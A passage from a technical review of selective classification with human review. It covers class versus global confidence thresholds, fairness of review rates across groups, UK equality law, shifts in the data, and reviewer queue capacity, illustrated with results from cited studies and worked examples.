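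"Error rate" here means the share of accepted cases truly belonging to a class that the model labels wrongly. The residual error rate of a predicted class is the share of accepted cases assigned to that class that are labeled wrongly. If the class is a disease, the first is the chance that an automatic result misses the disease in a patient who has it, and the second is the chance that an automatic diagnosis of the disease is wrong. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) argues that a selective classifier should meet its accuracy target by both measures.

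Lin and colleagues compared SCRIB with two existing rules. SGR applies one threshold to the top probability and limits only the overall error rate. LABEL uses quantiles computed within each true class, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. They also tested a version of SCRIB that kept its search but forced all classes to share a threshold. The tests covered two collections of sleep recordings (ISRUC and Sleep-EDF), heart recordings (ECG) and chest X-rays. The target was 15% for the ECG data and 10% for the rest. The table shows the average excess over the target, in percentage points, counting a class that met its target as zero.

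| Dataset | SGR (one threshold) | LABEL (class quantiles) | SCRIB's search, shared threshold | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF | 16.90 | 7.21 | 16.32 | 0.89 |
| ISRUC | 8.60 | 4.23 | 8.79 | 1.78 |
| ECG | 46.23 | 21.58 | 7.71 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-ray | 5.67 | 6.43 | 13.69 | 3.71 |

In Sleep-EDF, 68% of the samples come from people who are awake, a state that is easy to recognise. About 5% come from N1, a sleep stage that is hard to recognise. SGR can meet its overall limit with the waking samples and still mislabel a large share of the N1 samples it accepts. On the ECG data, it sent more than 90% of recordings to experts, and the average class was still 46 points over the target.

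Class quantiles roughly halved the excess on three datasets, but they control label coverage, which doesn't limit the error rate among accepted cases.

On the X-rays, class quantiles did slightly worse than a single threshold. There were only 34 COVID-19 images, half for setting thresholds and half for testing, so a difference of 0.76 points is very weak evidence. Even SCRIB's lead over the best alternative was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

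The comparison favours SCRIB in two ways. The score measures exactly what SCRIB minimises, while the other rules were designed for different targets with the same numerical value. The excess figures also don't account for how many cases each rule sent to experts. Protecting the hard classes could also raise the overall error rate. In another test on ISRUC, the overall error rate was 4.8% with SGR, 11% with LABEL and 7.6% with SCRIB.

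In a separate experiment that bears more directly on calibration, Lin and colleagues changed the search to minimise overall errors, the same objective as SGR, and measured accuracy across all review loads. The best possible score is 100.

| Dataset | One threshold | Tuned class thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with true probabilities | 90.12 | 89.89 |
| Chest X-ray | 89.39 | 89.32 |
| Sleep-EDF | 96.50 | 96.62 |
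| ISRUC | 87.55 | 90.77 |
| ECG | 77.03 | 82.55 |

In the synthetic data the model's probabilities are exactly right, so Chow's rule applies and class thresholds can't beat a single threshold. They did 0.23 points worse, a small loss of about half a standard deviation. On ISRUC and the ECG data they gained 3.2 and 5.5 points, most likely because confidence on those two datasets meant different things in different classes. Lin and colleagues also suggest biases in the classifier as a possible cause. This is good evidence that class thresholds can help even when all errors count equally. But these thresholds were fitted to labelled errors, so an operator who simply takes the 80th percentile of each predicted class can't expect the same gains.

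Class-specific thresholds can also fail for lack of data. *Rejection Strategies for Handwritten Word Recognition* (Koerich, 2004) tested a system that reads city names on envelopes from a list of about 80,000. One rule based each name's threshold on the model's average probability for correctly read examples of that name, and another on how often the name appeared in training. Neither worked well. The training set had 12,023 words, so most names had no examples. The best rule ignored the class and used the gap between the two most probable names. Rejecting 30% of words with this rule raised accuracy on the accepted words from about 78% to 94%.

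### Percentiles in the chest X-ray study

In their chest X-ray study, Aperstein and colleagues describe both a global percentile threshold and a separate one for each condition. An operator would want to see the two compared, but the results tables leave out the global threshold. The tables compare the separate thresholds with no rejection, and entropy with a second uncertainty measure.

The thresholds show how much the conditions differ. For an enlarged heart, the entropy threshold on the PadChest collection was 0.58, so probabilities between about 27% and 73% counted as uncertain. For fluid in the lungs (edema), the threshold was 0.69, very close to the maximum of 0.693, so only probabilities between about 46% and 54% counted as uncertain.

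| Collection | Rejection rates for the four conditions | Conditions with a higher AUC after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 15% to 36% | 3 of 4 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 25% to 46% | 1 of 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9% to 3% | 4 of 4 |

Rejection made results worse on the NIH images. For consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, the system rejected 43% of cases, and the AUC on the remaining cases fell from 73.3 to 68.0. If high entropy had marked the errors, the AUC should have risen. On MIMIC-CXR, the gains were half a point or less.

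Two of the study's conclusions don't match its tables. Aperstein and colleagues suggest that rarer conditions are more prone to rejection, but effusion (fluid around the lungs) has the highest rejection rate in all three collections and is the second most common of the four conditions. They also report an average AUC of 0.83 with entropy-based rejection and 0.79 without it. The simple average of the four figures behind the 0.83 is 0.80, which would make the improvement about 0.01 rather than 0.04.

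### Errors at high confidence

Percentile thresholds and recalibration help little when a model's confidence scores rank its predictions badly. When Lin and colleagues used dropout to measure confidence on the ECG data, predictions with higher confidence were less accurate, and no threshold could reduce the error rate.

Training a classifier on labels from a language model may make ranking worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. One set learned from 3,800 human labels and others from about 25,000 labels by GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. The ranges cover four types of classifier.

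| Source of training labels | Average confidence on errors | Share of errors above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63% to 70% | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% to 75% | 11% to 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 72% to 80% | 21% to 39% |

If a moderation team reviews everything below 90% confidence, it will miss 2% to 14% of the errors made by a classifier trained on human labels and up to 39% of the errors made by one trained on Qwen3.5's labels. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more accurate overall in three of the four types, so some of them may still let fewer errors through in total. The language models also supplied more than six times as many labels as the humans did, and more training data could itself raise confidence.

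Roughly two in five of GPT-5.2's "hostile" labels were wrong, compared with about one in eleven labels in the other class, based on the counts Hakimi and colleagues give. A team using these classifiers should therefore check calibration separately for each label.

Whether percentile thresholds would help depends on the model's confidence in its correct predictions, but Hakimi and colleagues report confidence only for the errors. If training on a language model's labels raises confidence in both correct and wrong predictions without changing their order, a percentile threshold computed on the new scores still finds the same errors. If training raises confidence mainly in the wrong predictions, they rank as less uncertain within their class, and reviewers will see fewer of them under either rule.

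## Are equal review rates fair?

Thresholds at the same percentile give every class the same review rate, which is one kind of equal treatment. An operator could instead aim for the same residual error rate in every class, so that accepted labels are equally reliable, or for the same share of errors caught. When some classes are harder than others, equal review rates leave large differences between classes on both of these measures. In the three-class example, separate thresholds sent 20% of each class to review. Reviewers caught 87.5% of the errors in class A and 30% of those in class C. Among accepted labels, 0.31% were wrong in A and 35% in C.

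Simple arithmetic links the three quantities. If a share *e* of a class's predictions are wrong, people review a share *r* of the class, and they catch a share *s* of its errors, then

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*).

If two classes have the same *r* and the same *s*, their residual error rates differ by the same factor as their original error rates. All three quantities can therefore be equal only if the classes are equally error-prone or reviewers catch every error. If people reviewed 20% of both A and C and caught half the errors in each, the residual error rate would be 1.25% in A and 25% in C.

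Equal residual error rates require very unequal review rates. Class A labels are right 98% of the time without any review. To make accepted B and C labels as reliable, reviewers would have to check more than half of the B predictions and more than 90% of the C predictions.

### Review as a protection or a burden

Which of these an operator should equalise depends partly on what a review does to the person concerned.

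Human review can protect people from a model's mistakes, but equal review rates can still leave more of those mistakes uncorrected in one group than another. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) discusses models that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no drain, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated. Suppose the model misses the fluid in 40 of 100 such patients, and in 5 of 100 patients who have both fluid and a drain. Radiologists review 20 X-rays from each group and find 8 of the 40 misses and 4 of the 5. This leaves 32 patients with a wrong result in the first group and one in the second.

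For other people, a review is a burden. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers loan applicants whom a model labels as low or high risk. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records tend to get uncertain predictions, so a lender sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and depend on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 creditworthy applicants whom the model correctly labels low risk. The lender reviews 10% of one group and 30% of the other, each review takes five days, and officers wrongly refuse one in ten of the applicants they review. The second group waits three times as long on average, and 30 of its members are wrongly refused a loan, compared with 10 in the first group. Because the model labelled all these applicants correctly, the difference in harm comes entirely from the unequal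 review rates.

One measure of the burden is the share of correct predictions that people review. The counts in the three-class example give both this share and the share of errors caught.

| Predicted class | Threshold | Share of errors caught | Share of correct predictions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Global | 75% | 9% |
| A | Separate | 87.5% | 19% |
| B | Global | 89% | 43% |
| B | Separate | 53% | 14% |
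| C | Global | 97.5% | 85% |
| C | Separate | 30% | 13% |

Separate thresholds spread the burden fairly evenly, at 13% to 19%, but give class C much less protection than class A. The global threshold protects all three classes fairly well, but sends 85% of the correct C predictions to unnecessary review. The case for equal review rates is therefore strongest when review is mainly a burden.

In a lender's review queue, an applicant whom the model labels high risk faces a refusal and has reason to want a review, while an applicant labelled low risk can only lose time or the loan from one. A lender that sets thresholds by predicted class can review a larger share of refusals than of approvals, although it also has its own reasons to check approvals.

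An institution can also use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of this "strategic abstention".

### Equal rates by class, unequal rates by group

A class is what the model predicts, such as "low risk". A group is a set of people the predictions affect, such as women or people over 60. Equal review rates across classes don't guarantee equal review rates across groups, as this invented example of 1,000 loan applicants shows. The lender reviews the most uncertain 20% of each predicted class. Group Y has shorter credit histories than group X, so its members tend to get more uncertain predictions.

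| Predicted class | Group | Applicants | Reviewed | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | X | 680 | 100 | 15% |
| Low risk | Y | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| High risk | X | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| High risk | Y | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Both | X | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Both | Y | 200 | 80 | 40% |

People review 160 of the 800 low-risk predictions and 40 of the 200 high-risk ones, which is 20% of each class, but a member of group Y is more than twice as likely to face a review. If the two groups had equally uncertain predictions within each class but different shares of each class, a global threshold could give them different review rates, and class thresholds would prevent that. But class thresholds can't correct a difference between groups within the same class.

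*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) measured review rates by group in an online mathematics tutoring service. Its models predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. A teacher would handle the most uncertain 20% of predictions, with one cut-off for all students. The study tested three types of model on 1,493 students.

| Students | Review rate across the three models |
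|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19% to 22% |
| Years 5 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 13) | 15% to 18% |
| Years 9 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 16) | 22% to 29% |
| Weakest quarter of students | 16% to 17% |

A single cut-off doesn't always produce large gaps between groups. It produced nearly equal review rates by gender, without using gender, but not by school year. Mitton and colleagues don't consider the difference between years unfair, because older students get harder questions, which the model is probably less sure about. They add that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each year group.

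Other results in the paper cast some doubt on that explanation. Harder questions tended to have lower entropy, because the model often predicted confidently that the student would fail. The review rule instead used a score based on how much predictions varied under dropout, but question difficulty alone explained at most 1.5% of the variation in a closely related measure.

Mitton and colleagues also count the low review rate of the weakest students as a sign of fairness, since it shows that the model doesn't send struggling students to teachers by default. This treats review as a burden, but if a review means that a teacher looks at a student's work, the students who most need a teacher get the least attention. The loss may be small, because the queue isn't very good at finding errors. The predictions sent to teachers were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest, so reviewing 20% of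 predictions would catch about 27% to 29% of the errors.

### How a confidence cut-off can widen gaps

In 2020, Jones and colleagues showed that reviewing uncertain predictions can raise average accuracy while leaving some groups further behind. They took five datasets on which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts, applied a single confidence cut-off to all predictions, and measured each group's accuracy on the predictions that passed. In one dataset, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so the model tends to get blond men wrong.

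Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the cut-off became stricter. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only the most confident half of predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. As a result, predictions in the worst group went from 1.5 times as likely to be wrong as those in the second-worst to five times as likely. Accuracy in the worst group fell on the celebrity photographs, and on the other three datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

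A confidence cut-off affects groups differently because their errors fall in different places on the confidence scale. We can score each prediction by its confidence, with a plus sign if it is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The cut-off sends predictions near zero to review, on both sides. In a group where most scores are well above zero, the wrong predictions are mostly close to zero, so a large share of them go to review. In a group where most scores are below zero, many errors are confident, and the cut-off sends a larger share of the correct predictions to review than of the wrong ones.

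The table below uses the same cut-off for three invented groups. In each group, the signed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people review every prediction that scores between −1 and 1.

| Average signed score | Accuracy before review | Review rate | Share of errors caught | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 48% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% | 74% | 68% |
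| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 62% | 32% |

Reviewers check a larger share of the last group's predictions than of the first's, yet they catch a smaller share of its errors, and two thirds of its accepted predictions are wrong. A group can therefore have a high review rate and still be poorly protected. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, a stricter cut-off raises the accuracy of a group's accepted predictions if its accuracy before any review is at least 50%, and lowers it otherwise.

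They also compared the cut-off with a neutral benchmark, which accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random regardless of group. On average, every group then has the same share of its errors caught and the same share of its correct predictions reviewed. The real cut-off was substantially worse than the benchmark for the worst group. Matching the benchmark at every cut-off is hard when one group has many more errors. If both groups start above 50% accuracy but one has four times the error rate of the other, the higher-error group's density of predictions at the very lowest confidence must be at least four times the other group's. Otherwise, reviewers who check the least confident predictions catch too few of the higher-error group's errors.

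Thresholds set by predicted class wouldn't solve the X-ray problem, because an X-ray where the model missed fluid gets the same "no fluid" threshold as the X-rays of healthy patients.

These experiments show how large the gaps can get, but they don't measure how common such gaps are. Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts and strengthened the shortcut in the X-ray data by selecting training images so that drains and fluid went together 90% of the time. Their most successful remedy was group DRO, which trains the model to minimise its loss on whichever group that loss is highest for. This made accuracy before review more similar across groups. Stricter cut-offs then improved accuracy for the worst group at close to the benchmark rate, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires each person's group label during training but not when the model is in use.

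Later work also finds that abstaining doesn't by itself make predictions fairer. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, let models abstain on up to a quarter of cases. The error rate fell, but the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups didn't, and methods that never abstained scored best on five of the six fairness measures. This supports the warning from Jones and colleagues but doesn't replicate their test, because they studied gaps in accuracy rather than in outcomes.

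### Very small groups

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that a confidence cut-off sends the smallest groups to review most often, because a small sample supports only weak conclusions. They illustrate this with a standard formula. If *K* of the *N* people in a sample have a characteristic, the estimated rate in the population is (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2). When nobody in the sample has it, the estimate is 20% for a sample of three and about 1% for a sample of 100, so the model should be much less sure about the smaller group.

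Minorities are more likely to be in small groups of people with identical recorded characteristics. O'Neill and Costello sorted the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, into such groups. They found 37% of the non-white people in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people.

It is less certain that small cells lead to frequent review. O'Neill and Costello also point out that standard training methods merge small groups into larger ones, and a model trained this way may give a small group the confidence that suits the larger one. The small group's members would then get confident errors instead of extra reviews, much like the patients without drains. The outcome probably varies by model, so an operator needs to measure it.

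Their own classifier instead abstains when there is enough evidence that neither label suits a whole cell. One such cell contains 126 criminal defendants with the same recorded characteristics, 45% of whom reoffended within two years. Predicting that all of them will reoffend, or that none will, would be wrong for dozens of people. This rule abstains on 9.6% of the defendants in that dataset, but on 50.4% of the people in Adult, which would overwhelm most review teams. A reviewer who sees only the recorded characteristics can't do any better on these cases, so review is worthwhile only if the reviewer has new information.

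Small groups also make fairness hard to check. If the true review rate is 20%, the observed rate in a group of 40 people will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should use statistical tests that account for group size, because fixed limits on the gap between groups raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones.

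### When unequal review may be unlawful

Sargeant and colleagues analyse uncertainty thresholds under UK equality law. A person makes every decision in their setting, and the threshold determines what that person sees. *Selective abstention* hides the model's uncertain predictions, so the person decides those cases unaided. *Selective friction* shows every prediction but puts a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. The paper contains a legal argument and two hypothetical cases, one on credit and one on reoffending, but no experiment.

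The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold probably doesn't qualify, because entropy also depends on data quality and on how well the model fits. A claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible, and a court would assess it in three steps.

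1. The claimant identifies a rule that applies to everyone. An entropy threshold is such a rule.
2. The claimant shows that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that longer waits and less consistent decisions are enough.
3. The institution may defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrong decisions. It has to deal with less discriminatory alternatives, among which the paper lists recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and friction.

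The second step depends on the facts of each system. For example, a claimant would have little basis for a gender claim over the tutoring models, because their review rates were so similar across genders. The claim is stronger if a gap in review rates comes from poor calibration that the institution could have fixed.

At the third step, an institution would need evidence that people decide the uncertain cases better than the model does. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most decision-makers who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance. Sargeant and colleagues describe these decision-makers as lenders, but the study was about judges setting bail, so it is only indirect evidence about credit.

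The paper concludes that friction is legally safer than abstention, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still has the model's prediction. It is unknown whether friction leads to better decisions. A yellow flag on a "low risk" label might prompt a cautious or prejudiced loan officer to refuse an applicant whom the model would have approved.

UK public bodies also have a duty to investigate possible bias. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the facial recognition software it used was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. A public body that plans to send uncertain cases to human review would therefore be wise to measure review rates by group first.

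The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives some protection to people whose cases a threshold does not send to human review. It permits significant decisions without human involvement in most cases, but the person affected can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. This helps a refused loan applicant more than someone a model has wrongly cleared, who may not know there is anything to contest.

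### Choosing a review rate for each group

In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let the operator choose a review rate for each group. Their method then looks for the most accurate classifier that has those rates and satisfies demographic parity, which means that among people not sent to review, every group receives the positive label, such as "good credit risk", equally often.

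The resulting rule gives each group its own band of probabilities to review. For example, it might review men with a probability of good credit between 0.40 and 0.55 and women with a probability between 0.30 and 0.48. People above their group's band get the positive label, and people below it get the negative label. Widening a group's band raises its review rate, and moving the band changes how many of the group's unreviewed members get the positive label. Without the parity condition, the rule would be a percentile threshold on confidence within each group.

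The bands, like percentiles of predicted-class scores, can be set without true labels, but the operator needs to know each person's group. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that the review rates come close to their targets no matter how poor the original classifier is. With two groups and 10,000 unlabelled examples from each, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that both rates are within about 2.4 percentage points of the target. Tied scores can still make the rates miss their targets, as happened with a random forest on the Adult data until Schreuder and Chzhen added a little random noise to the scores.

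They tested equal review rates of 1% to 20% for men and women. On the Adult dataset, reviewing a fairly small share of people met the parity condition and matched or exceeded the original classifier's accuracy. On a German credit dataset, they report that a 1% review rate was enough to keep the original accuracy. That dataset has only 1,000 people, with 200 in each test set, so a 1% review rate means reviewing about two people, and the results varied a lot between repetitions.

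An operator can also set a higher review rate for a disadvantaged group, assuming that reviewers are accurate and fair. Schreuder and Chzhen warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption. Suppose the system decides 80% of cases in each of two groups without review, and approves 30% of those cases in each group. If reviewers then approve 60% of the cases they review from one group and 20% from the other, the overall approval rates are 36% and 28%, even though the automated decisions satisfy parity exactly.

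### Reviewing confident predictions that look unfair

Every rule so far sends the least confident predictions to human review, which misses confident errors. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes IFAC, which also sends confident predictions to review if they look discriminatory. It checks each prediction for unfairness in two stages.

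In the first stage, IFAC checks for patterns across a group. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with the same qualification. IFAC treats a large enough gap as a warning. In the second stage, it compares the ten people most similar to the individual within a reference group, here white men, with the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points between the two sets, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair. The next step depends on both this result and the model's confidence.

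| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | accept | send to review |
| Apparently unfair | send to review | reverse the label automatically |

Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong and therefore safe to reverse, but no person checks the reversal.

In the main experiments, IFAC gave unfair predictions priority for human review. Suppose people can review 200 of 1,000 predictions. If IFAC marks 80 as unfair, people review all 80 and the 120 least confident of the others. If it marks 250, people review the 200 most confident of those and IFAC reverses the other 50, which leaves no reviews for predictions that are only uncertain.

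Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on US income data with about 80% of predictions automated. A random forest was 78% accurate before any review. Its accuracy on the automated cases rose to 83% when people reviewed only the least confident predictions, and to 80% with IFAC. The confidence rule also widened the gap between groups in the share of high earners whom the model labelled low earners. That share fell for white men but rose for other groups, and the largest gap was 40 percentage points, between white men and Black women. With IFAC, the largest gap was 20 points. On a dataset about reoffending, the two methods were equally accurate with a random forest, and IFAC again had smaller gaps, though by less than on the income data.

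Two predictions that IFAC sent to review illustrate what a person could add, although no reviewers took part in the study. In both, the model had labelled a Black woman in her thirties who worked in management as a low earner, while most of the similar white men had high incomes. In the first case, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the label. In the second, they had the same education and hours, so a reviewer might change it. But the second woman's income may in fact be low because her employer underpays her, and changing the label would then make the prediction less accurate. Cases like this may account for some of the three points of accuracy that IFAC loses.

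### Should thresholds depend on group membership?

The main argument for group thresholds is that other thresholds can't guarantee equal review rates across groups. In the loan example, reviewing 20% of each predicted class sent 40% of group Y's predictions to review, and only thresholds that take group membership into account can fix both groups' rates at 20%. Group thresholds also make sense when the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy in different groups, just as separate class thresholds make sense when classes are miscalibrated.

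Equal review rates help much less with confident errors. If the model makes most of its errors on a group with high confidence, raising that group's review rate mainly sends more correct predictions to review until the threshold is very strict. It is more direct to train the model to serve the group better, as Jones and colleagues did, or to look for errors using a sign other than low confidence, as IFAC does.

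One objection to group thresholds is that they treat people differently because of race or sex. Under the Equality Act, a good motive, such as undoing a disadvantage, is no defence to direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues list group thresholds as a less discriminatory alternative without considering whether the thresholds might themselves be direct discrimination. That may depend on whether the law would count an extra review as less favourable treatment, which is more plausible for a loan applicant facing a delay than for a patient whose X-ray gets a second look.

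A practical objection is that the operator may not know a person's group, or may have no right to ask. Group DRO needs that information only for the training data. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a way to decide which medical images to send to people. The method accounts for how reliable the model is for different groups without requiring a patient's group at prediction time. These approaches avoid asking each person, but they can't set a group's review rate exactly.

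An operator may also have too little data to set a separate threshold for each group. Lenders and colleagues distinguish six groups by sex and race, which means twelve thresholds if there are two predicted classes. At roughly 250 held-out scores per threshold, an operator would need at least 3,000 examples, and many more if some combinations are rare. Moving each threshold towards the one for the whole class would make it more stable but would make review rates less equal.

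More review may also not help a group if reviewers are biased against it, and an institution could use a strict group threshold to delay unwanted applicants. A supporter can reply that an uncertainty score can cause the same delay without mentioning any group, and that an explicit group threshold is easier for an auditor to find. In either case, an auditor would need more than the review rates, including correct labels for some accepted predictions and the reviewers' error rate for each group.

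## What happens to the review load when the data or the staffing change?

*Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* (Peeters, Alves and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the review load can move from its target when new data don't resemble the held-out set. The model estimates the risk that a nodule, a small spot on a lung scan, is cancerous. Its uncertainty score is the average entropy of 20 networks' predictions. The researchers set cut-offs on 883 nodules from a Danish screening trial, then applied them to 374 nodules from patients at a Dutch hospital.

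| Cut-off | Flagged in the screening data | Flagged in the hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 10% | 27% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 15% |

A team that expected to check 37 of the hospital's nodules would have received about 101. The extra reviews had a purpose, because the model did poorly on the nodules that the 90th-percentile cut-off flagged. Its AUC was 0.62 on those and 0.90 on the rest (an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

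About 7% of the screening nodules were malignant, compared with 55% of the hospital ones. This difference in class mix alone could explain why the share flagged rose from 10% to 27%, if the cut-off had flagged about 43% of the malignant screening nodules and 7% of the benign ones. But the nodules within each class differed too. The hospital's benign nodules averaged 9.3 mm across, against 6.5 mm in the screening trial. The model's predictions tended to be less certain for larger benign nodules, so both differences probably contributed.

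### Changes in class mix and changes in scores

In the three-class example, the global threshold reviews 10% of A predictions, 50% of B and 90% of C. If the next 10,000 predictions contain 7,000 As, 1,500 Bs and 1,500 Cs, and the distribution of scores within each predicted class stays the same, the global threshold flags 700 + 750 + 1,350 = 2,800 predictions instead of 2,000. Separate thresholds still flag 20% of each class, or 2,000 in total.

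Separate thresholds lose this advantage if scores rise within the classes. If a dirty lens multiplies every uncertainty score in the toy example of cats and automobiles by 1.5, the separate thresholds flag 6 of the 20 images instead of 4, while the global threshold flags 5 instead of 4.

Real shifts often do both, because the items predicted as one class can come from several true classes. In the three-class example, separate thresholds flagged 40 of the 300 correct C predictions and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, for a total of 100 out of 500. If three times as many real Cs arrive and nothing else changes, there will be 900 correct C predictions and still 200 wrong ones. The same threshold will then flag 120 + 60 = 180 of 1,100, so the review rate for C will fall from 20% to about 16%.

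*Label shift* is a change in how common the true classes are while the examples within each class stay the same. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, give the example of flu season, when flu becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. They point out that class thresholds tuned on old data can't adapt to this, but that the model's probabilities can be adjusted. To do so, the operator multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of flu when 10% of patients have it. If flu rises to 40% of patients, the multiplication gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 for flu and 0.70 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.47 for no flu, and rescaling makes the chance of flu 72%. Both the predicted label and the confidence have changed,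 so the operator must then recompute any percentile threshold.

An adjustment for class frequency can also reduce the review load by accepting the wrong cases without review. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. They applied the models to a new group of 123 patients, 28 of whom died, and shifted every predicted risk so that the average matched the death rate in a sample of the group. The system then built conformal sets with a 90% target and skipped review only for patients whose set contained just "survives".

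| Rule, with the model based on clinical data | Sent to review | Share of deaths accepted as "survives" |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original risks | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, shifted risks | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds by true class | 95.6% | 1.7% |

When the researchers shifted the risks, label coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so an operator watching only coverage and workload would have seen an improvement. Separate thresholds for each class protected the patients who died, but mainly because they sent nearly everyone to review. At this target, a finite threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths, and the 31-patient samples used to set thresholds contained about seven on average. The figures also varied widely between random splits, and the 42.5% had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

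The review load can stay about the same even when a model makes many more errors. Yu and colleagues applied their river-temperature classifier to ten other monitoring stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, up from 7% on the Columbia River. Chow's rule had sent 31% of the Columbia days to review, and it sent between 8% and 36% at the new stations. At the station with the 83% error rate, at least 47% of days therefore received a wrong label without review.

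Yu and colleagues also tried a gate that measures how far a day's weather and river readings lie from the training data. It flagged every day at all ten stations for review. This is safe if there are enough accurate reviewers, but the classifier then saves no work. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a system needs local calibration before sustained use.

### How many cases a team can clear

Let λ be the number of predictions per day, *r* the review rate, *k* the number of reviewers and μ the number of cases each reviewer clears in a day. Singh and colleagues give the standard condition for a stable queue:

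λ*r* < *k*μ.

Ten reviewers who each clear 220 cases a day can handle 2,200, or 22% of 10,000 daily predictions. A 20% review rate sends them 2,000 cases a day, which leaves a little slack. If the class mix shifts and the global threshold starts flagging 2,800 a day, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 6,000 after ten days. If one reviewer is off sick, the remaining nine can clear only 1,980 a day, so a backlog grows even at the original 20% rate.

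The time per case matters as much as the number of cases. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that longer checks push reviewers closer to capacity and lengthen the wait for everything else. If each check takes a fifth longer, the ten reviewers clear about 1,833 cases a day and fall behind by 167 a day, even though the classifier and its threshold haven't changed. This could easily happen after a switch to a queue with more hard cases.

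Waits become long well before arrivals reach the reviewers' capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. If one reviewer can clear 20 cases an hour, the average time from arrival to decision, by a standard queueing formula, is 1/(20 − arrivals per hour) hours. That is 15 minutes with 16 arrivals an hour and an hour with 19.

A short surge creates a limited backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) analyses a fixed cap on review time and shows that if the work arriving over any run of days exceeds capacity by at most *B* in total, the backlog never grows by more than *B*. Three days at 2,800 cases a day would leave our ten reviewers with a backlog of 1,800. Once arrivals returned to normal, their 200 spare reviews a day would clear it in nine days. If arrivals exceed capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit.

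In the mathematical model in *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026), a growing queue justifies a higher uncertainty cut-off, because each new case delays all those behind it, while a drop in the classifier's reliability justifies a lower one, because more accepted predictions are wrong. But a drop in reliability also tends to lengthen the queue, so an operator may have reason to move the cut-off both ways at once. When the arrival rate and the classifier's unreliability are together too high, no cut-off can meet a safety standard without the queue growing without limit, and the operator has to add staff, take fewer cases or repair the model. The analysis assumes that the operator knows when reliability has dropped, which is a strong assumption, as the river stations show.

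### Spending a fixed number of reviews

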